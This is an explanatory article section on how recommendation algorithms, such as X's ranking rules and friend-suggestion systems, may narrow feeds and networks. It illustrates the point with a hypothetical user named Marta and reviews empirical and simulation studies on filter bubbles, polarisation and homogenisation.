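The 0.75 multiplier is the most direct. A stranger's post needs a score a third higher to tie with an original post from a followed account. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that the multiplier also applies to replies and reposts from followed accounts. When one of Marta's friends reposts somebody she has never heard of, the repost gets the same reduction as a stranger's post. The code also contains a multiplier of 0.00001 for strangers' posts in the feeds of brand-new users. It would almost entirely remove these posts, but it is off by default.

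The share of Marta's feed that comes from strangers depends on the model's predictions as well as the discount. If the model predicts that she will respond strongly to strangers' posts, they can fill much of her feed despite the discount.

X also applies stricter safety checks to posts from authors the user doesn't follow. It skips 26 of these checks when the user follows the author, so it can hide a post from non-followers while still showing it to followers. The reasoning is that a cautious spam filter makes mistakes, and a mistake matters more when it hides something the user asked for. Some of the stricter checks may also keep hostile posts away from people on the other side. Mick reports that once X labels a post as insulting people, it stops showing the post in the "For You" feeds of anyone who doesn't follow the author.

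Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* that X also began to favour posts by people who follow each other in July 2026. The August code adds 15 to the reply weight for their original posts, making it 20. If Marta's brother-in-law follows her back, his post's score rises from 0.032 to 0.182, and the post still comes third. But if they sometimes argued online and the model gave her a 3% chance of replying, the post would score 0.582 and come first. A rule that favours existing relationships can therefore expose people to a different point of view, provided that the relationship already crosses the political divide and the two people still talk.

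### Popularity, exploration and variety

Other parts of a ranking system work against personal narrowing, and popularity is the oldest of them. NYU's CSMaP explained in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* that in the 2023 system, live data on how people were reacting to a tweet gradually outweighed everything else and pushed the predicted probabilities close to 1. A widely discussed tweet could therefore reach Marta whatever her tastes. This gives people something in common, as Sunstein wanted, but it can also crowd out minority interests and make everyone's feed alike.

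The current scoring formula doesn't include a post's total likes, but popularity still affects which posts become candidates. According to Mick, strangers can find a post in one more way after its first like, and in another after its 32nd.

Exploration means showing some items whose appeal is still uncertain. If a feed always showed the items with the highest predictions, there would be no chance to find out whether people like new posts. In the August code, X could lift one post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to about 15th or 16th place in the feed. By December, Mick reports, the follower limit was 50,000, and X showed these posts only to people who read the language they were written in.

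The code also contains a more elaborate method, switched off by default, called a multi-armed bandit after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. For each candidate post, it draws a plausible like rate at random from the range that fits the evidence, and it picks the post with the highest draw. A post that 3 of 10 viewers liked might really appeal to 10% of people or to 60%, so it will sometimes be picked over a post that 400 of 1,000 viewers liked. As more viewers respond to a post, the range narrows and chance has less effect on the choice.

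This kind of exploration reveals more about posts than about people's tastes. The unknown author in Marta's 16th slot still comes from the candidates that X gathered for her, and could easily be another left-wing nurse. To find out whether she might enjoy reading a calm conservative, X would have to show her posts that the model predicts she will ignore.

X also limits repetition. It multiplies the score of an author's second post in a feed by 0.625, the third by 0.4375 and the fourth by about 0.34, with a floor of 0.25. These figures fit a simple formula for the nth post:

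multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹

The next step takes roughly the top 150 posts and picks a set that balances high scores with low similarity between posts. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the balance. At 1, only scores would count, and X had it at 0.65. "Ways to bring difference back into feeds" covers the mathematics of such methods.

X needs separate rules for variety because its ranking model scores each post without reference to the other candidates. This keeps a post's score stable and lets X reuse scores for up to three minutes when someone refreshes the feed. But the model would also score the tenth complaint about hospital funding as if it were the first. The limit on repeated authors does not help if ten different nurses wrote the complaints. The similarity step might help, depending on how it measures similarity. If it compares posts by topic, it could treat two posts from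 opposite sides of the hospital funding debate as similar and drop the opposing view.

X predicts what Marta will like from her reactions to the posts she sees, so it gets no new evidence of how she would react to posts it ranks too low to reach her. None of these rules fully corrects this. Whether these gaps in evidence grow as people keep using a feed depends on how often exploration, popularity or the user's own searches fill them, as discussed in "Whether recommendations narrow over time".

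## Whether recommendations narrow over time

A feed that favours what Marta already likes might stay just as narrow for years or keep getting narrower. People who expect it to keep narrowing usually point to a feedback loop. The feed determines what Marta can click on, her clicks train the software, and the software picks her next feed. A topic that rarely appears in the feed gets few clicks, which the software may treat as a sign that she isn't interested.

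### A preference of six to five

A model with two topics shows how far such a loop can go. Suppose an app shows Marta 100 posts in each round, all about either nursing or baking. She always clicks on 60% of the nursing posts and 50% of the baking posts she sees. The app shows 50 of each in the first round, then divides the posts in each later round in proportion to her clicks in the round before.

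Marta starts by clicking on 30 nursing posts and 25 baking posts, so nursing gets 30/55 of the next round's places, or 54.5%. She then clicks on about 33 nursing posts and 23 baking posts, and nursing's share rises to 59%. If sₜ is nursing's share after t rounds, then

sₜ₊₁ / (1 − sₜ₊₁) = (0.6 / 0.5) × sₜ / (1 − sₜ)

The odds in favour of nursing grow by a factor of 1.2 each round. After 10 rounds they are 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2 to 1, which gives nursing 86% of the feed, and after 20 rounds its share is 97%. Marta still likes baking nearly as much as nursing, but she has almost stopped seeing it. The app has gained little, since her clicks have risen only from 55 per 100 posts to just under 60.

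Now suppose the app sets aside 10 of the 100 places and always splits them evenly between the topics. Nursing's share then follows

sₜ₊₁ = 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.6sₜ / (0.6sₜ + 0.5(1 − sₜ))

and settles near 77%, because the reserved baking posts keep attracting clicks, and those clicks win baking some of the other places.

The feed would also narrow far more slowly if the app counted every click since the start instead of only the latest round, because old clicks would dilute new ones.

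| How the app divides the places | Nursing after 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the last round's clicks | 86% | 97% | 100% |
| The same, with 10% split evenly | 73% | 77% | 77% |
| By all clicks since the start | 63% | 66% | 100%, very slowly |

The loop occurs only if the app uses the number of times Marta clicks on a topic to measure how much she likes it. Dividing her clicks on each topic by the number of posts she was shown on that topic would recover her true click rates of 60% for nursing and 50% for baking. If the app divided the feed in proportion to those rates, nursing would stay at 54.5%. But if it put the posts with the highest predicted click rate first, nursing would fill the feed straight away. X's scoring formula uses predicted responses to each post, so a feed like X's could be narrow from the start, without a loop. In practice, a few baking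 posts would remain because some are better than some nursing posts.

The model also assumes that Marta never gets bored. Suppose instead that her click rate on nursing posts fell by 4 percentage points for every 10 points that nursing's share of the feed rose above 50%. At a 75% share, she would click on both topics at the same rate, and the narrowing would stop. The model leaves out search, friends who send her recipes, and other apps.

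### When interests change as well

Marta's tastes stay fixed in the two-topic model. At DeepMind, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, asked what happens if seeing an item also changes a person's interest in it. They write μₜ(a) for the user's interest in item a at time t, with positive numbers for liking and negative numbers for dislike. They call the user's interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they began. In the weak form,

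lim sup ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞ as t → ∞

which allows interests to return to normal between extremes. In the strong form the ordinary limit is infinite, so they leave and don't come back.

Jiang and colleagues proved that showing an item endlessly leads to weak degeneracy under mild conditions. Above some level of interest there must always be some chance of a further rise, and below it some chance of a further fall. Even interest that nearly always drifted back to its starting point could meet these conditions, because a rare run of rises would eventually carry it past any level, though perhaps after longer than a human life. Strong degeneracy also requires that each change be limited in size and that, at the extremes, interest keep moving further out by at least a fixed amount on average.

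Jiang and colleagues also simulated five recommenders for 5,000 rounds. Each recommender showed five items at a time. The simulated user was more likely to click on items of greater interest, and each response shifted that interest slightly. Four of the recommenders soon narrowed to the five items whose appeal grew fastest. The fifth chose at random, but it too eventually drove interests to extremes. Recommenders with perfect knowledge of the user drove interests to extremes fastest, while those that spent time testing uncertain items were slower. Yet adding random trials to a recommender with perfect knowledge could speed up the process, because the trials uncovered the items with the fastest-growing appeal. As a remedy, Jiang and colleagues propose steadily adding new items, so that the system never has to keep showing the same one indefinitely.

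Their results describe what would happen to a person whose interests worked this way, but don't show whether anyone's do. They acknowledge that designers typically don't know how a real user's interests develop.

A feedback loop can also work through other people, since collaborative filtering learns from everyone's clicks. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. Each user chose one item per round, based on its position in the list and a good but imperfect estimate of how much they would enjoy it. In one version, the researchers trained each recommender once, after 50 rounds, and ran the simulation for another 50. In the other, they retrained it in every round after the tenth.

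They then paired users with similar profiles and measured the overlap in what each pair had consumed. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both users had consumed divided by the number that at least one had. If Marta and a colleague have each read four posts and two are the same, the index is 2/6, or 0.33. People with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so the researchers compared each pair's overlap with what it would have been under ideal recommendations.

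When the system was trained only once, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. With constant retraining, the overlap rose above that level under every method except random choice, and it kept rising without making users better off. Users who benefited less from the system generally resembled their nearest neighbour more. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues weighted the data to account for what the system had shown people, which made users better off and less alike. This supports the point about Marta's click rates that some of the harm comes from treating clicks as if recommendations had not influenced them.

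### Narrower or more alike

Marta's feed became narrower, while Chaney's users became more alike. To measure the two outcomes separately, Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, give every item a position on a scale of genres. Variety within people is the average variance of what each person consumes. Difference between people is the variance of their individual averages. The strength of the filter bubble is the ratio between the two:

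filter bubble effect = difference between people / variety within people

The table works this out for Marta and one colleague, with two posts each on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Marta reads | Colleague reads | Variety within people | Difference between people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 and 4 | 6 and 8 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Each has narrowed | 2.5 and 3.5 | 6.5 and 7.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 16 |
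| They have become alike | 4 and 6 | 4 and 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In simulations by Anwar and colleagues, recommenders that relied on past consumption steered everyone towards the same blockbusters. This lowered the ratio the study uses to define a filter bubble, so by that definition the bubble weakened.

That result is easy to overinterpret. In the last row of the table the filter bubble is gone, but Marta reads no more widely than before, and she and her colleague no longer have anything different to tell each other. Sunstein might welcome the shared experience, while Han would see more sameness.

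The simulations also suggest that the recommender's design matters. When it offered the most popular items within each genre, instead of the most popular overall, people became more alike and each person's consumption became more varied.

### Films, songs and podcasts

Early evidence about real users came from MovieLens, a research website that recommends films to people who rate them. *Exploring the Filter Bubble* (Nguyen, Hui and colleagues, 2014) measured how similar films were by comparing the tags viewers had given them. It found that the recommendations narrowed slightly over time. But the range of films people watched narrowed less among users who followed the recommendations than among other users, and those who followed them also gave their films higher ratings.

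The people most exposed to the algorithm did not narrow most, contrary to what the simplest version of the filter bubble claim predicts. Nguyen's *Taking Recommendations Improves Consumption Diversity* compares users who followed film recommendations with users who did not, at the beginning and end of their rating histories. This helps to show whether the two groups already differed at the outset, but it cannot rule out that people who follow recommendations are more open to new films and would have kept exploring anyway.

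A much larger study found the opposite association. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, drew on about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million users over 28 days in July 2019. They represented each song as a vector, with songs that often share a playlist close together, and scored each listener by

GS = (Σ wⱼ cos(sⱼ, m)) / Σ wⱼ

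where sⱼ is a song's vector, wⱼ is the number of times the person played it and m is the average of everything that person played. A score near 1 means that all the songs are alike. For the vast majority of paying users, the songs that Spotify's playlists and radio stations chose were more alike than those the users chose themselves. Listeners whose variety grew between July 2018 and July 2019 had moved away from algorithmic listening.

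Recommendations may have narrowed what people listen to, or people may turn to them when they want more of the same and search when they want something new. Spotify has a commercial reason to care which explanation is right, because among users who played similar numbers of songs, those with varied tastes were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave the service.

Anderson and colleagues also report that the variety in a person's listening is stable. Variety scores from July 2018 had a correlation of 0.72 with scores from the following month and 0.56 with scores from a year later. For this comparison, however, they ranked each user against others who listened about as much, so the correlations show only that people mostly kept their places relative to one another. Everyone's listening could still have narrowed by the same amount, because that would not have changed the ranks.

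*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment at Spotify with 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, the app showed all of them a shelf of ten podcasts. For one group, a neural network picked the podcasts based on each user's music listening and demographic details. The other group got the most popular podcasts among people of their own age group, gender and country.

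Holtz and colleagues found that personalised shelves raised podcast plays by 28.9%. They measured variety with Shannon entropy, −Σ s ln s, where s is the share of a person's listening in each podcast category. Entropy is zero for someone who plays only comedy and 0.69 for someone who splits their plays evenly between comedy and news. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.51% lower in the personalised group. Holtz and colleagues say this difference is not causal, though later writers often cite it as the effect of personalisation. Personalisation persuaded more people to try a podcast, so the listeners in the two groups were different kinds of people.

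They therefore made a separate estimate for people who would have listened whichever shelf they were shown. Personalisation lowered the entropy of their listening by 0.070, roughly the drop from an even split between two categories to a 68 to 32 split. Listeners in the personalised group also became 5.96% less similar to one another on the researchers' measure. Pariser described this pattern, while Anwar's simulated recommenders produced the reverse.

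The experiment provides little evidence about the feedback loop, however, because Holtz and colleagues never updated the recommendations during the two weeks, and the shelf disappeared once a user had played or followed a podcast. Personalisation narrowed listening at once, but nobody yet knew whether it would go on narrowing. There was a hint that it might affect later choices, since entropy was also 3.31% lower for plays that began elsewhere in the app, where the recommendations were the same for both groups. That comparison, too, covers only people who chose to listen.

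*Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) reports that people listened to a larger range of music after they joined Spotify. A larger range makes two people more likely to overlap by chance, but after adjusting for this, the researchers found that users' listening became less similar. This effect grew over time and was stronger for heavy users. People's listening can therefore become less alike even as each person's range widens. Recommendations may not be the cause, because joining Spotify also gives people access to a vast catalogue.

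### Information cocoons

Chinese researchers often call the problem an "information cocoon", a term Sunstein introduced in 2006. Short-video apps are an obvious place to look for one because they choose nearly everything a user sees and can learn from how long the user watches each clip, even if the user never likes one.

Sukiennik, Gao and Li (2024) studied a year of viewing records from a large Chinese short-video platform and found that narrowing looked stronger when they sorted videos into finer categories. For example, an app might keep showing a user videos about food, travel and health while the food videos narrowed to sourdough. Counting only broad topics would not reveal this change. But the proportion of users in a bubble stayed roughly constant over the year, which is more consistent with feeds that are narrow for some people than with feeds that narrow steadily for everyone.

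How much a user can do to get out is the subject of Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*. They had a language model play 200 users, with tastes drawn from real people's histories, through eight rounds of recommendations. In one run the model had instructions to choose some items outside the user's tastes. In another it had instructions to rely heavily on the recommender. The researchers retrained the recommender after each round and calculated

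escape potential = categories shown to explorers / categories shown to passive users

A value near 1 means that exploring makes little difference to what the recommender offers. In a test on film data, the variety of recommendations fell more slowly when users explored than when the researchers switched to a different algorithm, so users' behaviour can matter more than the choice of algorithm. However, a language model instructed to explore can't show how often people explore.

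Feng and colleagues also report that mixing in a few random recommendations did not help, which seems to contradict the two-topic model, where 10% of the places kept baking from disappearing. The results may differ because Feng and colleagues' score compares the variety that explorers and passive users see. Suppose explorers see 12 categories and passive users see 8. If random items add two categories to both feeds, the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.4, so the score gets worse even though everyone sees more variety. Random items could therefore widen people's feeds without giving them more control over what they see.

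Tang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *Mitigating Filter Bubble from the Perspective of Community Detection*, measured the effect of one round of recommendation. They used data from Gowalla, a social network where people recorded the places they visited, and sorted users and places into communities according to who had gone where. On average, a person's own community accounted for 78% of the places in their history and 90% of the places in their top 20 recommendations. The odds that a place came from the person's own community therefore rose about 2.5-fold in one step, from about 3.5:1 to 9:1, compared with 1.2-fold for Marta.

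The increase was generally larger for people who already stayed mostly within their community. For those who strayed most, the recommendations contained slightly fewer places from their own community than their histories did. Tang and colleagues expect repeated rounds of recommendation to strengthen the effect. Their figures cover only what the software recommended from old records, so they don't show whether people would follow the recommendations.

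### News over months and years

The best long-term evidence comes from news, because researchers can ask people to donate their browsing records. Earlier work compared different people over a short period. The Reuters Institute's *Why people that use search, social, and aggregators have more diverse news* reports the finding in its title but raises two doubts about it. The extra variety may come from more partisan outlets, which not everyone would consider an improvement. People who find news through search or social media may also differ in age, education or interest in news from those who go directly to a newspaper's site.

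Kiddle, Kroon and colleagues (2026), in *Do news access pathways moderate filter bubbles?*, address the second doubt by comparing people with themselves. They collected about a year of browsing from 179 people in the Netherlands. They asked whether people who use search a lot read more varied news than people who don't and, separately, whether the same person reads more varied news when they use search more. For the second question, if Marta gets 40% of her news through search in March and 10% in April, they compare her March with her April, so her age, education and politics can't explain a difference in how varied her news was.

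Kiddle and colleagues found that people read a wider range of outlets and topics when they came to news through search or social media than when they went directly to a site. The advantage in outlets shrank with sustained use, while topic variety changed over time in much the same way whichever route people took. The study measured topic variety by how far the articles differed in meaning, so reading the same story on five sites would not produce a high score.

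This is the closest test so far of whether people's news narrows as they keep using these services, and it gives the filter bubble claim limited support. Search and social media first widened the range of outlets people visited, but part of that gain later disappeared. The range remained at least as varied as when people went to news sites directly, whereas a runaway loop would eventually have pushed it below that level. The algorithms may have caused the loss by learning people's favourites, or people may have found a few outlets they liked and stuck to them. Browsing records can't show which happened, because they list the pages someone opened but not the links they scrolled past.

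Kiddle and colleagues warn that averages across people can mislead. If people with narrow interests used search most, a comparison between people would make search look harmful even if it broadened each person's reading. The study had only 179 volunteers, all in one country, so the size of these effects could easily be different elsewhere.

Kmetty, Stefkovics and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization of news diets over time*, used a longer record from Hungary, the Google browsing histories of 618 people from January 2018 to February 2023. For each news site, they compared the share of government supporters among its readers with the share in the whole group. If 40% of the group supported the government and 70% of a site's readers did, the gap was 0.30. They averaged the gaps across sites, giving more weight to sites with more traffic.

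The average moved up and down over the five years without a lasting rise. It fell sharply when the COVID-19 pandemic began and soon rose again. News made up only 4.6% of page visits, so even a strong feedback loop in people's news would have affected a small part of their browsing. The section "How much is the algorithm and how much is choice" discusses why readers sort themselves by party.

The Hungarian result weighs against the idea that audiences drift steadily apart, but the data have gaps where feeds are most powerful. The records omit what people did inside mobile apps or while signed out of Google, so they miss most activity on short-video apps. The index also measures how far audiences differ from one another, so it would not have changed if every reader in Hungary had dropped half the topics they used to follow, as long as the mix of supporters at each site stayed the same.

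A study that finds no change over time may also have started too late to see the narrowing. In the two-topic model with 10% of places split evenly, nearly all the narrowing happens in the first 20 rounds. Someone who began watching in round 30 would see a stable feed and might conclude that the loop had no effect. By 2018 many of the people Kmetty and colleagues studied had been using personalised services for years, so their news might have narrowed earlier and then settled, or it might never have narrowed.

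In 2023, Michiels and colleagues followed new users from the day they joined two western European news websites that used collaborative filtering. The range of topics recommended to a user fell slightly in the first weeks after sign-up. They found no evidence that the political range of the recommendations fell.

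## How recommendations shape whom people meet online

Marta's contacts affect what her feed can show her, because the accounts she follows are one of X's two main sources of posts. Platforms also suggest many of those contacts. If the suggestions keep coming from her existing social circles, she will meet fewer people unlike her, which is the third claim in the filter bubble argument.

### How software picks people to suggest

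Recommendation software often uses shared contacts to decide whom to suggest. If Marta and Carla both know Ana, they may know each other too, or get on if they met, so the software suggests each to the other. If they connect, the new link completes a triangle, which network researchers call triadic closure. *WTF* (Gupta, Goel and colleagues) describes Twitter's "Who to Follow" service, which created millions of connections a day using shared interests, common connections and related signals. Meta, X and LinkedIn give similar public explanations of their suggestions, according to *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues, 2026).

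Software can also match people by their profiles or behaviour, but shared contacts often work better. In *Who Should I Follow?*, Brzozowski and Romero recommended new people to users of a social network. Some patterns of shared contacts predicted whom users would follow significantly better than similar profiles or collaborative filtering did.

A friendship also needs the other person's consent. LinkedIn's "People You May Know" therefore predicts whether a member will send an invitation, whether the other person will accept it, and how much the two will interact afterwards. If there is a 40% chance that Marta would invite a nurse and a 90% chance that the nurse would accept, the chance of a connection is 36%. For a conservative accountant, with chances of 30% and 20%, it is 6%. Marta is nearly as willing to invite the accountant, but he appears far down her list because he is unlikely to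 accept.

### Eight people and one friendship between groups

In a hypothetical network, Marta, a nurse, is friends with two other nurses, Ana and Ben. Both are also friends with a fourth nurse, Carla, but Marta and Carla are not friends, and neither are Ana and Ben. Marta's brother-in-law, Karl, belongs to a cycling club with the same pattern. He is friends with Lena and Otto, who are both friends with Pia, but Karl and Pia are not friends, and neither are Lena and Otto. The only friendship between the two groups is Marta's with Karl.

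An app now suggests to each person the non-friend who shares the most contacts with them. Marta shares two with Carla, one each with Lena and Otto, and none with Pia, so the app suggests Carla. Everyone else gets the person at the opposite corner of their own square. If they all accept, the number of friendships rises from 9 to 13 and the number of triangles from zero to eight. The share of friendships that cross between the groups falls from 11% to 8%, although nobody has rejected anyone. Carla and Pia both love baking, but the app doesn't suggest them to each other because it ranks people only by shared contacts.

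The example is too small to show what happens next in a real network. Each nurse now knows all the others, so the app's next suggestions would have to come from the cycling club. In a hospital with hundreds of staff, the app could keep suggesting colleagues for years.

Suggesting friends of friends can increase mixing between groups if the software doesn't favour people with many shared contacts. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and 90% of each person's friends are in that person's own group. A randomly chosen friend of a randomly chosen friend is in the person's own group 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. So 18% of suggestions would cross between the groups, compared with 10% of existing friendships. Dantas Franco and colleagues cite two earlier models in which triadic closure, where friends of friends become friends, reduced segregation and one in which it increased the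 tendency of similar people to connect.

### Twitter before and after "Who to Follow"

Twitter introduced "Who to Follow" over about a week from 30 July 2010. *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* (Su, Sharma and Goel, 2016) compared the four weeks before with the four weeks after. The number of new follow links rose by 22%, from about 7.7 million to 9.5 million a day, and the share that closed at least one triangle rose from 72% to 75%. This implies that nearly nine in ten of the additional links closed a triangle. The median number of triangles closed by a new link rose from five to seven.

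The most popular accounts gained most. Accounts with at least 100,000 followers gained new followers about 50% faster than before, while those with fewer than 10,000 gained them roughly 15% faster. To explain the difference, Su and colleagues modelled a suggestion as two random steps, first to someone the user follows and then to someone that person follows. In a random network, the chance of reaching account j is approximately

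P(j) ≈ dⱼ / |E|

where dⱼ is the account's number of followers and |E| is the number of follow links in the whole network. An account with ten times as many followers therefore gets ten times as many suggestions. If users accept suggestions at the same rate, every account's following grows by the same extra percentage, say 0.05% a day. But accounts with over a million followers had been growing by only 0.1% a day, compared with 0.3% for those with 100 to 1,000. The extra 0.05 points raise the first rate by half and the second by a sixth. In data from 2015, users were also over three times as likely as average to accept suggestions of the most popular accounts.

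Marta and Karl might therefore both start following the same celebrity, which would give them something in common without bringing them closer. The share of new follows that the followed person returned fell from 38% to 36%.

The study has no data on politics, so some of the new triangles may have joined people who disagree. Some users would also have found the same accounts later without the suggestions. Su's 2018 thesis, *Recommendation systems on social networks*, provides better evidence that suggestions change people's networks. It includes a randomised experiment on the same Twitter service and reports drastic changes to individual users' networks.

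Four weeks may also be too short to judge the effects. In simulations for *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (2023), suggesting friends of friends could at first make people's numbers of contacts more equal, but made them much less equal in the long run. Some effects lasted after the researchers turned the suggestions off, partly because links made through suggestions had influenced which links people formed on their own. "What happens to political views when the feed is changed" describes a real case in which X users followed new accounts after researchers switched on the algorithm.

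### Can shared contacts divide a network?

Many models explain polarisation by assuming that people seek out those who agree with them. Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021), in *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, asked whether suggestions based only on shared contacts could have the same effect. Dantas Franco and colleagues, whose team includes Santos, give the rule as

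chance of suggesting j to i ∝ [cᵢⱼ(1 − 2ε) + ε]^η

where cᵢⱼ is the number of contacts that i and j share, ε is a small allowance for chance, and η sets how strongly shared contacts count. The table applies the rule to Marta's first suggestion, leaving out ε.

| Strength η | Carla (2 shared) | Lena or Otto (1 each) | Pia (0 shared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
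| 3 | 80% | 20% | 0% |

In the later model, each simulated user accepts the suggestion and drops an existing contact at random, because people can pay attention to only so many others. Once everyone has had a turn, opinions change according to

new xᵢ = γxᵢ + K × (average of tanh(αxⱼ) over i's contacts)

Here x is an opinion, negative on one side and positive on the other. Since γ is 0.99, an opinion fades slowly unless contacts reinforce it. K sets the strength of their influence. The tanh function limits how much influence an extreme contact can have, and α sets how quickly influence reaches that limit. With the researchers' settings, a connected network that stays fixed or changes at random always ends up agreeing on one side or the other, so any lasting division must come from the suggestions.

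Santos and colleagues found that favouring people with many shared contacts produced close-knit communities whose opinions could stay far apart. They call these "inadvertent echo chambers" because nobody in the model was trying to avoid disagreement. In a simulated population where contact with the other side brought some people closer to it and drove others away, connecting people with few shared contacts made opinions more moderate. In an article for the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Advanced Study, they argue that small changes to suggestions could significantly affect polarisation.

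Dantas Franco and colleagues added suggestions based on similar opinions. The network split when either similar opinions or shared contacts counted strongly enough. Matching by opinion produced two camps of about the same size, while matching by shared contacts produced one large group and many small opposing ones. But when the software already matched people strongly by opinion, giving some weight to shared contacts kept the network connected and opinions more moderate. An app that matched only on politics would be unlikely to suggest Lena to Marta, but one that also took into account their mutual friend Karl might.

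Veider, Jäger and Tang (2026), in *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks*, give a less favourable picture of friend-of-friend suggestions. They simulated 100 people, half holding each of two opinions, who sometimes copied a contact's opinion and sometimes replaced a contact with someone who agreed with them. When people could choose anyone who agreed, frequent replacement split the network into two large camps. When they could choose only friends of friends, the network broke into many small groups and some people were left with no contacts. Everyone in both versions wanted agreement, so the simulation shows what happens when software limits the choice of like-minded contacts, but not whether software makes people want them.

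These models leave out a lot, including people who ignore suggestions and friends who agree on one subject but not another. In *Auditing the Effect of Social Network Recommendations on Polarization*, Ramaciotti Morales and Cointet (2021) simulated how well-known recommenders would change real Twitter networks. Some of the recommenders increased polarisation and others reduced it.

### LinkedIn and useful strangers

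Suggestions can also lead people to useful contacts outside their close circles. In experiments in 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn randomly assigned over 20 million members to different versions of "People You May Know". Some versions led members to form more weak ties (connections between people who share few contacts or rarely interact), while others led to more strong ties. Researchers used the random assignment to estimate which connections helped people find jobs.

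They measured the strength of a tie by how much two people's contacts overlapped:

tie strength = M / (Dᵢ + Dⱼ − M − 2)

M is the number of shared contacts, Dᵢ and Dⱼ are the two people's total connections, and subtracting 2 excludes the pair from the count. In the original network of eight, a tie between Marta and Carla would have a strength of 2/3, and a tie between Marta and Lena would have a strength of 1/4.

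The researchers counted a connection as leading to a job when one person joined a company where the other had worked for at least a year, and the two had been connected for at least a year before the move. The experiment showed that the link between strong ties and more job moves in the raw data was misleading. The chance of a job move rose with the number of shared contacts up to about ten and then fell. When the researchers instead measured strength by messages exchanged, the weakest ties helped most. Weak ties produced more applications in highly digital industries, while strong ties produced more in less digital ones.

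The study measured jobs rather than tolerance, and a distant contact may have the same politics as a close one. Its results are also most informative about people who act on suggestions. Still, LinkedIn changed who connected with whom by changing its software, and the results give the company a practical reason to suggest contacts from outside people's closest circles.

### Like-minded groups of simulated users

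People might form like-minded groups even if platforms stopped predicting what each of them wants. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, tested this with 500 simulated users, whose profiles they based on a US election survey. A language model decided what each user posted and reposted and whom they followed. The researchers measured political separation with the E–I index:

E–I = (links between parties − links within parties) / all links

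The average over five runs was −0.84, which means that about 92 in every 100 links stayed within a party.

Half of each user's timeline in Larooij and Törnberg's study consisted of popular posts by people the user didn't follow. Popularity therefore influenced who got noticed, so their claim that the separation happened without recommendation algorithms isn't quite right. A better test is their chronological version, which chose strangers' posts by time instead and did not reduce the separation. Neither version predicted what a particular user would like. The researchers think the groups grew because users reposted partisan material, which introduced their followers to new accounts to follow.

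In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg warn that a simulation like this can show only a possible cause, since other causes might produce the same pattern. Language models also tend to exaggerate stereotypes. A model playing a left-wing nurse might follow only left-wing accounts because it associates that behaviour with such a person, whereas the real Marta also follows Karl. Models may also reproduce research findings about echo chambers from their training data. Larooij and Törnberg got similar results with two other language models, but those models could have the same faults.

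Simulations can be checked against studies of real people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) simulated 13,835 users and found that adding verified news to their feeds increased their engagement with news. A comparable study of people had found an effect in the same direction. This is some evidence that simulated users react to news as people do, but not that they choose whom to follow as people do. Larooij and Törnberg's result is a reason to doubt that removing personalised ranking would be enough to get people to mix, but it doesn't establish how much ranking contributes to separation on real platforms.

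### Dating apps

Dating apps can sort people by ethnicity or class more directly, because some let users filter out whole groups. After long criticism, Grindr, an app used mainly by gay and bisexual men, announced in 2020 that it would remove its ethnicity filter. Education filters can similarly separate people by class. But a filter that lets a majority avoid a minority can also help members of that minority find one another, much as Bruns argues homophily does.

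An app can also narrow whom users see when they have set no filter. In 2016, some users of the dating app Coffee Meets Bagel complained that they had stated no ethnic preference but mostly saw people of their own ethnicity. The company explained that users who said they had no preference still tended to choose people of their own ethnicity.

Even a mild preference for one's own group has a larger effect when an app predicts whether two people will like each other. Suppose everyone likes 20% of the profiles from their own group and 15% of those from another. The chance that both people like each other is then 4% within a group and 2.25% between groups. A like is 1.33 times as likely within a group as between groups, but a mutual like is 1.78 times as likely. An app that showed the most likely matches first would put everyone's own group at the top.

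However, people's preferences can change after contact. In a 2013 analysis of messages on the dating site OkCupid, the sociologist Kevin Lewis found that users mostly started conversations with people of their own racial background. But those who replied to a message from someone of another background then started more interracial conversations than they otherwise would have, although the effect faded after about a week. An app that never shows people of different backgrounds to each other would prevent that first message.

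Dating apps may still mix people more than meeting offline does. The sociologist Reuben Thomas found in 2020 that American couples who met online were more likely than other couples to differ in race, religion and education. However, people who date online may already have been more open to such relationships. The comparison with couples who met offline also does not show whether an app with different settings would mix people more or less. "Tolerance, biased judgement and social separation" covers separation offline.

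### Fewer posts from friends

People now spend little of their time on the largest social networks viewing friends' posts. In the US Federal Trade Commission's antitrust case against it, Meta reported that friends' posts accounted for 17% of time spent on Facebook in early 2025, down from 22% in 2023, and 7% on Instagram, down from 11%. Meta had an interest in stressing the decline because it wanted to show that it competed with video apps such as TikTok, but the judge cited the 2025 figures when he ruled in its favour that November. X has moved somewhat in the other direction by boosting posts between people who follow each other.

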